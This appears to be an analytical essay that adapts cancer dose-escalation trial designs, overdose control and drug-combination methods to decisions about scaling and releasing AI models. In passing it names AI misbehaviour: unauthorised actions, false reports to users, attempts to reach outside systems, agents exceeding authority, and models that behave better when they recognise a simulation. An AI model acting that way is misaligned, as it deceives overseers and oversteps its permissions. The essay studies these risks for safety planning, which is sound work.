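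The continual reassessment method aims for the target rate, so it can easily overshoot. Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998), in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, proposed a design that directly controls the probability of an overdose. As Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010) explain in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, investigators assign probabilities to the possible values of the maximum tolerated dose and update them after each result. They then give the next patient the dose whose chance of exceeding the maximum equals a preset limit, such as 25%.

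The limit determines how much worse an overdose counts than an underdose of the same size. At 25%, an overdose counts as three times as bad, because 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. At 10%, it counts as nine times as bad, and at 50%, as equally bad.

In a trial that began in 1999 at the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, the possible doses of the drug R115777 ran from 60 to 600 milligrams per square metre. The investigators first limited the estimated chance of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose to 30%, then gradually raised that limit to 50%. They reasoned that a low limit protects patients most at the start, when the maximum is least certain. After 33 patients, the calculated next dose was 328 milligrams, but the 95% interval for the maximum still ran from about 160 to 536 milligrams.

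Tighiouart and Rogatko review simulations in which overdose control gave fewer patients doses above the true maximum tolerated dose than the continual reassessment method did, but took longer to find the right dose when the limit was fixed. Raising the limit during the trial removed most of the delay.

### Patients still under observation

The original continual reassessment method needs complete results from earlier patients before choosing the next dose, which makes trials slow when harm can appear months after treatment. Overdose control can choose a dose from whatever results are in. *Sequential designs for phase I clinical trials with late-onset toxicities* (Cheung and Chappell, 2000) adapts the continual reassessment method so that patients can enter while earlier ones are still under observation. Each unharmed patient counts in proportion to how long investigators have watched them,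 while a harmed patient counts in full immediately. In the paper's simulations, a trial that would have taken up to 12 years took two to four, with similar accuracy and safety.

*Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* describes a head and neck cancer trial that gives a patient 60% weight after eight weeks without a dose-limiting toxicity, 80% after 12 weeks, and full weight after a year. The weight rises evenly between those points, reaching 89% at 30 weeks. If a dose causes such a toxicity in 30% of patients within the year, the statisticians set the chance of avoiding one through week eight at 1 − 0.6 × 0.3, or 82%, instead of the 70% they would use for a full year.

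An AI developer that releases a new model every few weeks must also judge the next step before it has finished learning about the last one. If half of a model's serious problems surfaced within 30 days, a model with 21 days of use and no serious events would count as 38% of a fully observed model with no serious events.

The result depends on choosing the right weights. When patients arrive quickly and harm comes late, the method can raise the dose too aggressively, because many patients look mostly safe before any of them could have fallen ill. One remedy is to suspend enrolment whenever the predicted risk at the next dose is too high. The problem is worse for an AI developer, since nobody has measured how quickly serious faults appear.

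### Whether toxicity rises steadily with dose

All three designs assume that a higher dose is never less harmful. *Is more better?* (2020) tested that assumption, and the equivalent one about benefit, on 115 reports of cancer trials published between 2008 and 2014. Brock, Homer and colleagues extracted 155 series of increasing doses with counts of dose-limiting toxicity, and 93 with counts of patients whose disease responded. They fitted each series with an S-shaped curve that could rise, fall or stay flat.

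Most of the toxicity curves rose with dose across nearly all types of treatment, though a few were flat or sloped slightly downwards. The response curves mostly stayed flat, even for chemotherapy. Brock and colleagues also cite a large trial of the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab, in which patients on 10 milligrams per kilogram did about as well as those on 2.

The evidence on toxicity is weaker than it looks. Half of the series had four dose levels or fewer, and some included fewer than ten patients. Brock and colleagues, whose paper was a preprint, also warn that investigators raise the dose when they see no harm and stop when they see it, which may exaggerate the upward trend in toxicity. The same bias would affect any record a developer compiled by scaling an AI system until something went wrong.

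There is less evidence for AI, and it is mixed. GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation of supply-chain attacks, but better in OpenAI's test of attacks on the surrounding security systems. No single rising curve fits both results, so a developer would need a separate curve for each kind of harm, and some of those curves might fall.

### Predicting capability before a training run

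AI developers forecast capability more often than harm. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company accurately predicted GPT-4's final log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code by fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted the share of short programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

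Other abilities were harder to predict. In one test, models judge whether a bet was a sensible decision, regardless of its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones scored worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted a much lower score than GPT-4 achieved.

No clinical investigator would choose a dose by extrapolating 10,000-fold. OpenAI could extrapolate that far because log-perplexity falls very smoothly with compute when a developer keeps its methods constant. But the forecasts that matter for safety are about what a finished system can do, and those abilities track log-perplexity much less closely than log-perplexity tracks compute.

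Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to predict finished systems' scores directly in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected results for about 7,000 versions of openly available models on six tests. For each test, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to the score that only the best 2% of versions exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score was about 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

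The researchers then checked whether curves fitted to one period's models still held for the next period's. On four of the six tests, the share of new models above the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. Mathematics was the main exception, because newer models kept scoring above the old curve at the same compute. The error averaged 2.2 percentage points across all six tests, compared with 3.6 for a forecast that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped only moderately.

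Larger models often scored below smaller ones right after pre-training, but the best scores after further training rose consistently with compute. A developer that wants to know how dangerous a training run could become should therefore forecast the strongest system anyone could build from it.

Zhang and colleagues tested each curve only within the range of compute that the earlier models had already covered, to avoid extrapolating, but a developer about to train the largest model yet needs a forecast beyond that range. The study's checks would still be useful after training, because an unusual number of new models above the curve would be a sign that methods had changed and the forecast needed redoing.

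METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are still behind the leaders, makes forecasting a requirement. The company would fit scaling laws to predict how much training compute its models would need to pass set scores on general and hazard-related tests. It would share the estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months, and its chief executive would receive regular forecasts of when the models might reach those scores.

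Above those scores, the company would write a safety case before each further scale-up of a leading model, arguing that the next run will not cross a dangerous capability threshold without the necessary protections in place. The case would draw on test results, scaling laws and records of the model's behaviour, and a third party would have to approve it. The company could not train further than the approved case allows. It would repeat the full assessment for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, and at least every six months.

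This is close to overdose control, with the capability threshold in place of the maximum tolerated dose. The template leaves many details for each company to fill in, and it sets no maximum acceptable probability that a forecast is wrong. Without that limit, two reviewers could reach opposite decisions from the same forecast.

### How expert forecasts have fared

Forecasts of AI progress have missed in both directions. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists when AI would match a team of top virologists on a difficult test of laboratory troubleshooting. They typically expected it around 2030 or later. Later testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

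The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. When the group graded its predictions for 2025 early the next year, it found that progress on the measurable ones had been roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted.

Both groups were forecasting dates, which is harder than forecasting the results of a single training run. A date depends on how much companies will spend and what that spending will buy, and a developer planning a run already knows how much it will spend. The specialists' mistaken virology forecast is still a warning for anyone setting a threshold, because it concerned a dangerous ability that existing systems were close to having.

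### An overdose limit for a training run

The figures in this example are invented. A developer's current model has a 50% time horizon of 8 hours, and the developer has promised not to reach 40 hours without stronger safeguards. In its past runs, each doubling of effective compute has multiplied the horizon by 1.5. The forecast error is half a doubling of the horizon for one doubling of compute, and it grows with the square root of the number of compute doublings.

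Raising the horizon from 8 to 40 hours takes log₂ 5, or 2.32, doublings. Each doubling of compute should add log₂ 1.5, or 0.585, doublings of the horizon, so a run with four times the compute should add 1.17, with an error of 0.5 × √2, or 0.71. The 40-hour threshold is 1.15 doublings above the forecast, which is 1.63 times the error. Under a normal distribution, the horizon has a 5% chance of reaching the threshold.

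| Effective compute of the next run | Forecast horizon | Chance of crossing 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 12 hours | under 0.1% |
| 4x | 18 hours | 5% |
| 8x | 27 hours | 26% |
| 16x | about 40 hours | 51% |

A 25% overdose limit allows the 4x run and narrowly rules out the 8x run. A developer that looked only at the central forecast of 27 hours would have considered the 8x run safe, with 13 hours to spare.

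The developer can also work out in advance what it could do next after each possible result. Wheeler and colleagues recommend this for drug trials, where investigators can list the doses that would follow every possible outcome in the next few cohorts. Here the limit stays at 25% and the forecasting rule is the same.

| Horizon measured after the 4x run | Largest next run allowed |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4.4x |
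| 18 hours (as forecast) | 2.5x |
| 24 hours | 1.7x |
| 36 hours | 1.06x, in effect none |
| 40 hours or more | None until the safeguards are ready |

Steps shrink as the threshold approaches, as they do in a cancer trial, whereas companies once scheduled tests at fixed multiples. But the limit on the chance of crossing the threshold applies to each step separately. A developer that took two steps, each with a 25% chance of crossing, would have a 44% chance of having crossed by the end.

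The current horizon is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.95 doublings. Including this error in the example raises the chance that a 4x run crosses the threshold from 5% to about 17%. The run would still pass a 25% limit but would fail a 10% limit, which would allow a run of at most about 2.8x.

Whether 25% is a sensible limit depends on the consequences of crossing the threshold. In a cancer trial, a dose slightly above the maximum somewhat raises the chance of harm, which doctors can often treat. A developer with tested safeguards ready for a 40-hour model loses little if it crosses early. But if those safeguards don't exist yet and a model past the threshold could do irreversible damage, the 25% limit is hard to defend, because it treats an overshoot as only three times as bad as an undershoot. Treating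 an overshoot as 99 times as bad gives a 1% limit, which in this example still allows a run of about 2.9x. That figure assumes a normal distribution, in which very large surprises almost never happen.

### Learning without observed harm

The clinical designs depend on data from patients who come to harm. O'Quigley and Conaway (2010), in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs*, explain that without starting guesses, investigators can't estimate the curve relating dose to toxicity until at least one patient has had a dose-limiting toxicity and another has not. These designs usually target a dose at which 20% to 33% of patients have such a toxicity. An AI developer that wanted less than one serious harm to outsiders in 1.2 million tasks would normally see none at any step, so its estimated curve would stay close to its starting guesses.

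The example avoids this problem because the developer forecasts capability, which testers measure in every model whether or not anything goes wrong. The developer can therefore compare each forecast with a result. It still has to justify the 40-hour threshold by argument, without data on harm.

Milder side effects also provide data. Wheeler and colleagues describe a trial of the cancer drug rViscumin in which investigators gave each new dose to one patient at a time. If that patient had a moderate side effect, too mild to be dose-limiting, two more patients had to take the same dose before anyone took a higher one. *Dose-finding designs for cumulative toxicities using multiple constraints* models the time to a patient's first moderate side effect alongside the time to the first dose-limiting one.

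The AI equivalents would be unauthorised actions inside a test, false reports to users, and blocked attempts to reach outside systems. These happen often enough to count. Suppose such events occur in one run out of 1,000 and the next model raises the rate to 1.5 in 1,000. A developer would need about 78,000 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the events happened once in a million runs, detecting the same 50% rise would take about 78 million runs of each model.

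The milder events are useful only if they rise and fall with the serious ones. Astra received fewer flags than Sol when OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, so a developer that had fitted its curve to those flags would have forecast a safer model. But the UK institute's simulation suggested that Astra was less safe than Sol. A developer should check each type of milder event against severe simulated failures before using it as a substitute.

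Someone also has to classify the events. In the rViscumin trial, the first dose-limiting toxicity occurred in patient 11. After a second occurred in patient 26, a safety committee reviewed the data and reclassified the first because it had resolved within a day. The committee then raised the dose for patient 27 based on the revised estimates. The committee may well have been right, but a company that reclassified an incident just before a larger training run would invite suspicion.

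### Abrupt new abilities

Extrapolating a smooth curve is a poor way to predict an ability that appears suddenly. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how testers score the task. If a task takes 50 steps and the model must get every one right, a model that is 90% reliable per step succeeds 0.5% of the time. At 95% it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% about 61%. Testers who tracked only completed tasks would see a sudden jump, even though per-step reliability rose gradually. They can forecast such abilities better by measuring the reliability of individual steps.

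This doesn't help with an ability nobody thought to measure, or with a new training method that changes the curve. In the invented example, suppose every run, whatever its size, has a 5% chance of an unforeseen jump past the threshold. The chance of crossing then rises from 5% to about 10% for a 4x run, and from 26% to about 29% for an 8x run. No run would be small enough to meet a 1% limit. Smaller steps reduce the ordinary forecast error but not this risk, so the developer would have to prepare its safeguards first or test saved copies of the model while training continues.

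Leaving out a cause of harm can be as damaging as getting the curve's shape wrong. Tighiouart and Rogatko report that when investigators in a lung cancer trial chose doses without accounting for an important predictor of toxicity, many patients had severe side effects while others received too low a dose. A forecast based only on training compute would make a similar mistake, because it would predict the same risk for two models with the same total compute but different amounts of reinforcement learning.

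Wheeler and colleagues advise investigators to simulate their design before the trial under many hypothetical scenarios, including extreme ones, such as several doses far below the maximum tolerated dose followed by one far above it. An AI developer could test its scaling plan in the same way. Before spending anything on chips, the developer would learn whether the plan allowed a run straight past the threshold in a scenario with a similar sudden jump.

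### Who supplies the starting guesses

In medicine, the starting guesses come from animal studies, earlier trials and doctors' experience. For the leukaemia trial, investigators used data from China, where doctors already prescribed a closely related drug. This made their guesses for the five doses (5%, 10%, 15%, 33% and 50%) close to the final estimates (6%, 12%, 17%, 36% and 53%).

Poor starting guesses matter less when many results follow. James, Symeonides and colleagues (2016), in *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology*, reran an early trial of the drug AZD3514 on paper with six kinds of starting guess, and every one led to the right dose. But an AI developer may train only one or two large models a year, so its starting guesses will influence its decisions for much longer.

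In borderline cases, the answer depends on those guesses. If the developer in the example assumed that each doubling of compute multiplied the horizon by 1.4 instead of 1.5, the chance of crossing with the 8x run would fall from 26% to 16%, and the run would pass. With a multiplier of 1.7, the chance would be 49%. A company that wanted the larger run could easily find reasons to prefer 1.4.

O'Quigley and Conaway describe a more transparent way to state such beliefs, in which statisticians write them as results from imaginary patients and give those results a fixed weight relative to results from real patients. A developer could similarly state how many real runs its assumptions should count for, and let an outside reviewer challenge that number. In METR's template, the third party that must approve the safety case before training could be that reviewer if it also had the developer's past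 forecasts.

A record of past forecasts and their results would improve the error figure most. If a developer had compared six past forecasts with their results and found a typical error of half a doubling, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.2 doublings. At 1.2, the chance of crossing the threshold with the 4x run would be about 25%, right at the limit.

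## Raising several quantities at once

The training run example raised effective compute and changed nothing else. A real release often changes several things at once, because a new model can arrive with new tools and reach new users in the same week. Cancer researchers face the same problem when they combine drugs. *Applying the Partial Order Continual Reassessment Method to High‐Dimensional Treatment Combinations* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 465 phase I trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute between 2000 and 2019. In 69% of the trials, patients took a combination. Tumours responded in 15.8% of patients on combinations and 3.5% of patients on single drugs, with similar rates of side effects.

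### Why doses of two drugs can't be fully ranked

A trial might test two drugs, A and B, each at a low and a high dose. If raising the dose of either drug never makes a patient safer, low doses of both are the safest combination and high doses of both are the riskiest. But nobody can say beforehand whether a high dose of A with a low dose of B is riskier than the reverse. Statisticians call such an incomplete ranking a partial order.

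Adding doses creates more pairs of combinations that can't be ranked by toxicity in advance. *How to design a dose-finding study on combined agents* grew out of a trial of vinblastine and nilotinib in children and adolescents with brain tumours. Three doses of one drug and four of another make 12 combinations, or 66 possible pairs. In 18 of those pairs, one combination has more of the first drug and less of the second, so it isn't known in advance which is more toxic.

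A single-drug trial looks for one maximum tolerated dose. With two drugs there is usually a line of equally tolerable combinations, from a high dose of A with a low dose of B to the reverse. *A clinical phase I dose-finding design with adaptive shrinking boundaries* adds that the drugs may strengthen or weaken each other, so the right combination can differ from the two single-drug maximums combined. According to *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents*, the best doses in a combination are seldom those found for each drug alone.

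### How combination trials choose the next step

The simplest solution is to fix the dose of one drug and raise the other. The combinations tested are then completely ranked, so any single-drug design works, but investigators never test most of the possible combinations and may miss a better one. *A Bayesian Adaptive Design for Combination of Three Drugs* (Tighiouart, Li and colleagues, 2016) keeps much of this simplicity while letting three drugs vary. At each stage, the method uses overdose control to choose the dose of one drug, given the current doses of the other two.

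Interval designs use only the share of patients harmed at the current combination. *A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs* (Barnett, George and colleagues, 2024) explains the best known of them, the Bayesian optimal interval design. With a target toxicity rate of 30%, and with 18% counted as too weak and 42% as too toxic, investigators move up if at most about 24% of patients had a dose-limiting toxicity, move down if more than about 36% did, and otherwise stay. Moving up means raising one drug by one level. If investigators have tried neither of the two moves, they choose one at random.

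Barnett and colleagues compared five designs of this type, all of which forbid raising both doses at once or skipping a level. In simulations, these designs identified the right combination about as often as designs that fit a full curve, and were safer in several scenarios. Few investigators use either kind. Fewer than 5% of oncology combination trials between 2011 and 2013 used anything other than simple rules like the 3+3, although *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* counts 99 papers that propose new designs for combinations.

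The statistician Nolan Wages and colleagues developed the partial-order continual reassessment method, which keeps the original method's single curve. Investigators list plausible rankings of all the combinations, fit the curve under each ranking, and after every cohort use the ranking that best explains the results.

*Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* (Mozgunov, Jaki and colleagues, 2022) introduces the method to doctors with a trial of two doses of two drugs, using starting guesses of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% for the risk of harm from the four combinations. If A is the more dangerous drug, the guess is 30% for high A with low B and 20% for low A with high B. If B is more dangerous, these two guesses are reversed. Suppose that none of three patients on high A with low B is harmed, but two of three on low A with high B are. Taking the guesses at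 face value, this result has a probability of 9.7% if B is more dangerous and 3.3% if A is. If the two rankings were equally likely beforehand, the probability that B is more dangerous is now about 75%.

The number of possible rankings grows very fast. Chen and colleagues give 48 for three drugs at two doses each, 24,024 for two drugs at four doses each, and over a billion for a real trial with 32 combinations of dose and schedule. Investigators need only enough rankings that, whichever combination turns out to be right, at least one places it correctly, with every safer combination below it and every riskier one above. Otherwise the trial can get stuck at a combination that is too weak or too toxic. Barnett and Mozgunov (2024) also found that risk estimates can shift in the wrong direction after a result, a weakness they call estimation incoherency.

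The trial that Mozgunov and colleagues helped to design varied three quantities: two doses of niraparib (an approved cancer drug), five doses of the experimental drug M1774, and two schedules for M1774 (daily or with breaks). That made 20 combinations. The doctors could not easily judge whole rankings of these combinations by risk, so the statisticians asked them to compare pairs. For example, 30 milligrams every day and 60 milligrams with breaks come to the same weekly amount, and the doctors were 90% sure that the daily schedule was riskier. They kept ten of the 14 proposed rankings.

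The plan let investigators raise only one quantity at a time, and neither the individual dose of M1774 nor its weekly average could more than double. A single dose-limiting toxicity in a cohort blocked any increase in niraparib or in the weekly amount of M1774. A safety committee could overrule the model.

Other statisticians model the interaction between drugs. One approach, which Chen and colleagues mention, adds an interaction multiplier to an ordinary dose-toxicity curve. A common form starts from the risk if the drugs acted separately. If drug A alone harms 10% of patients and drug B alone harms 20%, then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, are harmed by neither, and the combination harms 28%. The model then multiplies the odds of harm by a factor that it estimates from the trial data. A factor of 1 leaves the risk at 28%, and a factor of 2 raises it to 44%. Mozgunov and colleagues decided against such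 a model because three quantities would have required at least five parameters plus interactions, and their trial would enrol at most 54 patients.

### Conditions other than dose

Kimmelman (2012), in *A theoretical framework for early human studies*, argues that early trials search for an "intervention ensemble", the whole set of conditions under which a treatment works acceptably. The set includes the dose, the schedule, the accompanying treatments, the monitoring, the kind of patient and the length of follow-up. For example, telaprevir, a hepatitis C drug, reduced the virus when patients took it alone, but the virus soon returned in most of them. The response lasted when patients also took two standard drugs.

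Kimmelman thinks researchers should also find the edges of the set, and describes a gene therapy for Parkinson's disease whose developers did not do this. Their first trial varied only the dose, and by a single step. When the next trial missed its main goal, they suspected the follow-up was too short and they should have treated another part of the brain as well, but they had tested neither possibility.

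An AI model's conditions include its standing instructions, its monitors and the software around it. OpenAI's ExploitGym results showed how much these conditions matter, so a plan that raises capability, permissions and breadth has to keep them fixed or treat any change to them as a separate step.

Finding the edges exposes some volunteers to too little of a drug or too much. Kimmelman concludes that researchers cannot justify this risk by the benefit to patients, because one patient's benefit does not make up for another's harm. AI developers should look for the edges only in sealed environments, since people harmed outside them may never have volunteered.

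### Three axes with three levels each

The table lists three levels of each quantity for an invented developer. The developer can get a middle level of capability without another training run by limiting how long the new model reasons before it answers.

| Level | Capability | Permissions | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current model | Works in an isolated environment | 100 staff |
| 2 | New model, limited reasoning | Also reads the internet through a logged connection | 10,000 vetted customers |
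| 3 | New model, full reasoning | Also holds real credentials and runs unattended for eight hours | All customers |

We can write each combination as three digits, so that 3-1-2 is the new model with full reasoning, confined to an isolated environment and used by vetted customers. There are 27 combinations, which form 351 pairs. For 162 of those pairs, we can't tell in advance which combination is riskier. For example, we don't know whether the current model with credentials (1-3-1) is riskier than the new model without them (3-1-1). More than 90 billion rankings are possible, even if we count only those in which a combination with more total steps up is always riskier.

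When combinations can be ranked, the ranking is still useful after a failure. If the optimal interval design finds a combination too toxic, it also removes every combination with at least as much of both drugs. If the new model with full reasoning and internet access causes a dose-limiting event among staff (3-2-1), the same rule removes that combination and the five above it, which have the same model with equal or greater permissions and breadth. The other 21 remain available. The developer could still consider giving customers full reasoning in an isolated environment, or limited reasoning with more permissions.

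The plan may therefore end with several acceptable products. Anthropic's split between Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 already trades breadth against what the model will do. Mapping the whole boundary takes more work than finding one point on it. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* notes that trials looking for the full line of tolerable combinations need more patients than trials looking for just one.

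### Whether the effects add or multiply

Suppose the current model takes an unauthorised action in 1% of simulated tasks. The rate triples to 3% with the better model and quadruples to 4% if the old model gets wider permissions. The better model with wider permissions should then fail in 1 + 2 + 3 = 6% of tasks if the effects add, or 1 × 3 × 4 = 12% if they multiply. The 6% is close to the risk if the two causes acted separately, as in the drug model, and the 12% corresponds to an interaction factor a little above 2.

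About 150 independent runs of the combination are enough to tell whether the effects add or multiply. The developer would expect nine failures if they add and 18 if they multiply. If it treated 13 or more as a sign that the effects multiply, it would be wrong about 12% of the time when they add and about 8% of the time when they multiply. This assumes that the developer already knows the separate failure rates, which take more runs to measure. Telling a 3% rate from a 1% rate takes about 770 runs of each version. If all the rates were a thousand times lower, the developer would need about 160,000 runs of the combination instead of 150.

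The more worrying case is a failure that needs both changes. A weak model with credentials may not misuse them, and a strong model without credentials has none to misuse. Each change alone could leave the rate at 1% while the two together raised it to 20%. Neither formula would predict that, and only runs with both changes can reveal it. The Hugging Face attack was partly of this kind, since the agents needed both the skill to exploit the software server and a server connected to the internet.

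In Qu and colleagues' tests of real products, the rate of overstepping depended on both the model and the agent around it, but the results don't show whether the two effects add or multiply. To find out, a developer would compare the rates for every pairing of model and agent, the kind of grid Kimmelman suggests for early trials. Nine combinations of capability and permissions at 150 runs each would take only 1,350 runs in a simulation.

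### A complete plan

Raising one axis by one level at a time takes six steps from the lowest combination to the highest, whatever the order. With a 14-day observation window after each step, the plan lasts 84 days; with a 60-day window, it lasts 360 days.

| Step | Change | Combination reached | Starts, 14-day windows | Starts, 60-day windows | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New model, limited reasoning | 2-1-1 | Day 0 | Day 0 | Acceptable forecast of the chance of crossing a capability threshold |
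| 2 | Full reasoning | 3-1-1 | Day 14 | Day 60 | No dose-limiting event so far, with complete logs |
| 3 | Internet access | 3-2-1 | Day 28 | Day 120 | Simulated failure rate with internet access no higher than the effects predict if they add |
| 4 | Credentials and unattended work | 3-3-1 | Day 42 | Day 180 | The same for credentials, and monitors that can stop a session |
| 5 | 10,000 vetted customers | 3-3-2 | Day 56 | Day 240 | Misuse safeguards that outside testers failed to break |
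| 6 | All customers | 3-3-3 | Day 70 | Day 300 | Failure rate times planned runs below the limit on serious events |

A dose-limiting event at any step returns everyone to the previous combination and rules out every combination at or above the one that failed. The plan would also need a minimum number of runs for each window, because 14 days in which staff barely used the model would be too little evidence that the combination is safe.

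The six steps have 90 possible orders. This one raises capability first, while the model is confined and only staff use it. Permissions come next, because the developer knows all 100 users and can cancel their credentials within minutes. Breadth comes last, because it multiplies whatever failure rate remains. The weakness of this order is that staff are unlikely to include criminals, so the developer learns about misuse only at step 5, when the model already has all its permissions. A developer more worried about misuse could widen access at the lowest level of permissions first.

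Equal windows are probably a poor use of the time. If half of all problems surface within 30 days, then by day 84 the developer would have found about 80% of the problems that arise with the full model, 62% of those that arise with credentials, and only 28% of those that arise with public use. With a longer last window, the developer would find more problems, but everyone would already have the model. Lengthening the window for vetted customers would be more useful. With 60 days at step 5 and 14 days at each other step, the plan takes 130 days.

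### Which steps a developer could skip

The niraparib trial started in the middle of its grid, with the full approved dose of niraparib and the third of the five doses of M1774. The investigators could justify this with data from patients who had taken each drug alone. They included lower combinations in case they had to reduce the doses, but expected never to use many of them.

An AI developer often has similar evidence. If all its customers have used the current model with credentials for months without a dose-limiting event, combination 1-3-3 is acceptable, and so is every other combination with that model. The developer could then reasonably begin at 2-2-1, which gives staff the limited version of the new model with internet access. Four steps would remain, taking 56 days with the shorter window or 240 with the longer. But this start raises two axes together for the new model, so the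 developer should first run that combination in a simulation.

The developer could also skip step 1 if tests show that the new model is only slightly more capable than the old one, say within the 33% increase that ends a typical cancer dose sequence. If risk rises with capability, a clean result at full reasoning also applies to limited reasoning, so the developer would lose only the chance of an earlier warning.

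Simulated results are weaker grounds for skipping steps 3 and 4, because a model that recognises the simulation may behave better there than with real credentials. Developers could save time without skipping steps by running neighbouring combinations in parallel. *Seamless monotherapy-combination phase I dose-escalation model-based design* (Daniells, Jaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which patients on one drug and patients on the combination enter at the same time, and one statistical model uses both sets of results to choose the next doses. Similarly, half of the staff could use the new AI model with internet access while the other half used it without.

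Step 5 is the worst one to skip because it already increases the number of users a hundredfold, and the drug trial never allowed more than a doubling. Getting from 100 users to 10,000 by doubling would take seven steps. A developer that finds seven windows too slow could still let customers in gradually during one window and stop at the first serious event.

A developer can also shorten the plan by raising two axes together when their failures look different. The review of immunotherapy trials recommends combining drugs whose toxic effects don't overlap, partly because overlapping effects limit how far investigators can raise the doses. Failures from greater capability and broader permissions overlap heavily, because both show up as agents exceeding their authority. Adding users mostly brings new kinds of misuse, so a developer could more safely combine a small increase in breadth with a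 small increase in reasoning. If a failure could have come from either change, the developer would have to reverse both.

### Releases that raise several axes together

Companies rarely raise only one quantity at a time. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than its predecessor, and it went from a limited set of organisations to Business and Pro customers in a day. None of the drug-combination designs that Barnett and colleagues reviewed would have allowed that move. Anthropic came closer to raising one quantity at a time with Mythos Preview, as about 50 partners used the new model for eight weeks before the group quadrupled.

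Changing several things at once also makes it harder to identify which change had an effect. After OpenAI paused its long-running internal model, outsiders could not tell whether the retraining or the new safeguards had improved its behaviour, so they don't know which of the two the next model could do without.

The timetable explains much of this. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. A six-step plan with 14-day windows starting that day would have ended on 1 September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. With 60-day windows, it would have ended in June 2027. Starting in the middle of the grid or running steps in parallel would shorten the plan, but a developer that releases a significantly better model every six weeks can't complete the longer plan for any of them. It would have to release fewer models, or give most of them fewer permissions or fewer users.

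### Axes the developer doesn't control

A plan to raise one quantity at a time arguably covers only the developer's own choices. Even if the developer follows it exactly, other people may raise other quantities. Users grant agents more permissions than the default, business customers connect models to tools the developer has never seen, and competitors raise the capability available to the public whatever one company does.

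Clinical investigators face part of this problem because their patients take other medicines. During a trial they can forbid the dangerous ones and record the rest. A developer has comparable control in the first four steps, when the model runs on the developer's systems and only staff use it. Control weakens at step 5 and is mostly gone at step 6. Before step 5, the developer should therefore assume that customers will use the highest permissions the software allows, and test that combination even if the default is lower.

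A control group helps the developer tell the effects of a release from changes that nobody can prevent. The developer could leave a randomly chosen tenth of its customers on the current model during each window. If incidents rise in both groups, something outside the release has probably changed, but if they rise only among users of the new model, the release is the more likely cause. This works for harms that the developer can trace to a user, but much less well for an attack on an outsider who doesn't know which model was involved.

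If a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model during step 3, the developer's combination stays the same, but attackers can now use both models together. The developer would have to repeat the tests for the next step, as investigators might do if the standard treatment changed halfway through a trial. The rival's release also tempts the developer to skip steps. It doesn't make the developer's model any safer, though it may reduce the harm that the model adds.

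The common limits that OpenAI's Pachocki proposes would keep one quantity roughly constant for everyone who signed. Free Press Journal reports that he eventually wants a framework for successive limits, which would amount to a shared escalation schedule for capability. He acknowledges that publishing the measurements shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Hindustan Times raises the question of whether rivals and open-weight developers would accept such a cap.

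Even with full agreement, the cap would cover only part of the grid. Perplexity doesn't measure the gains from reasoning, so a company could stay under a perplexity limit while extending reasoning, permissions and breadth. This would be like capping the dose of drug A in a combination trial while letting every sponsor raise drug B. Mint quotes Pachocki as saying his limits would be based on perplexity "and other measurements". To close this gap, those measurements would have to cover what a model may do and how many people can use it.
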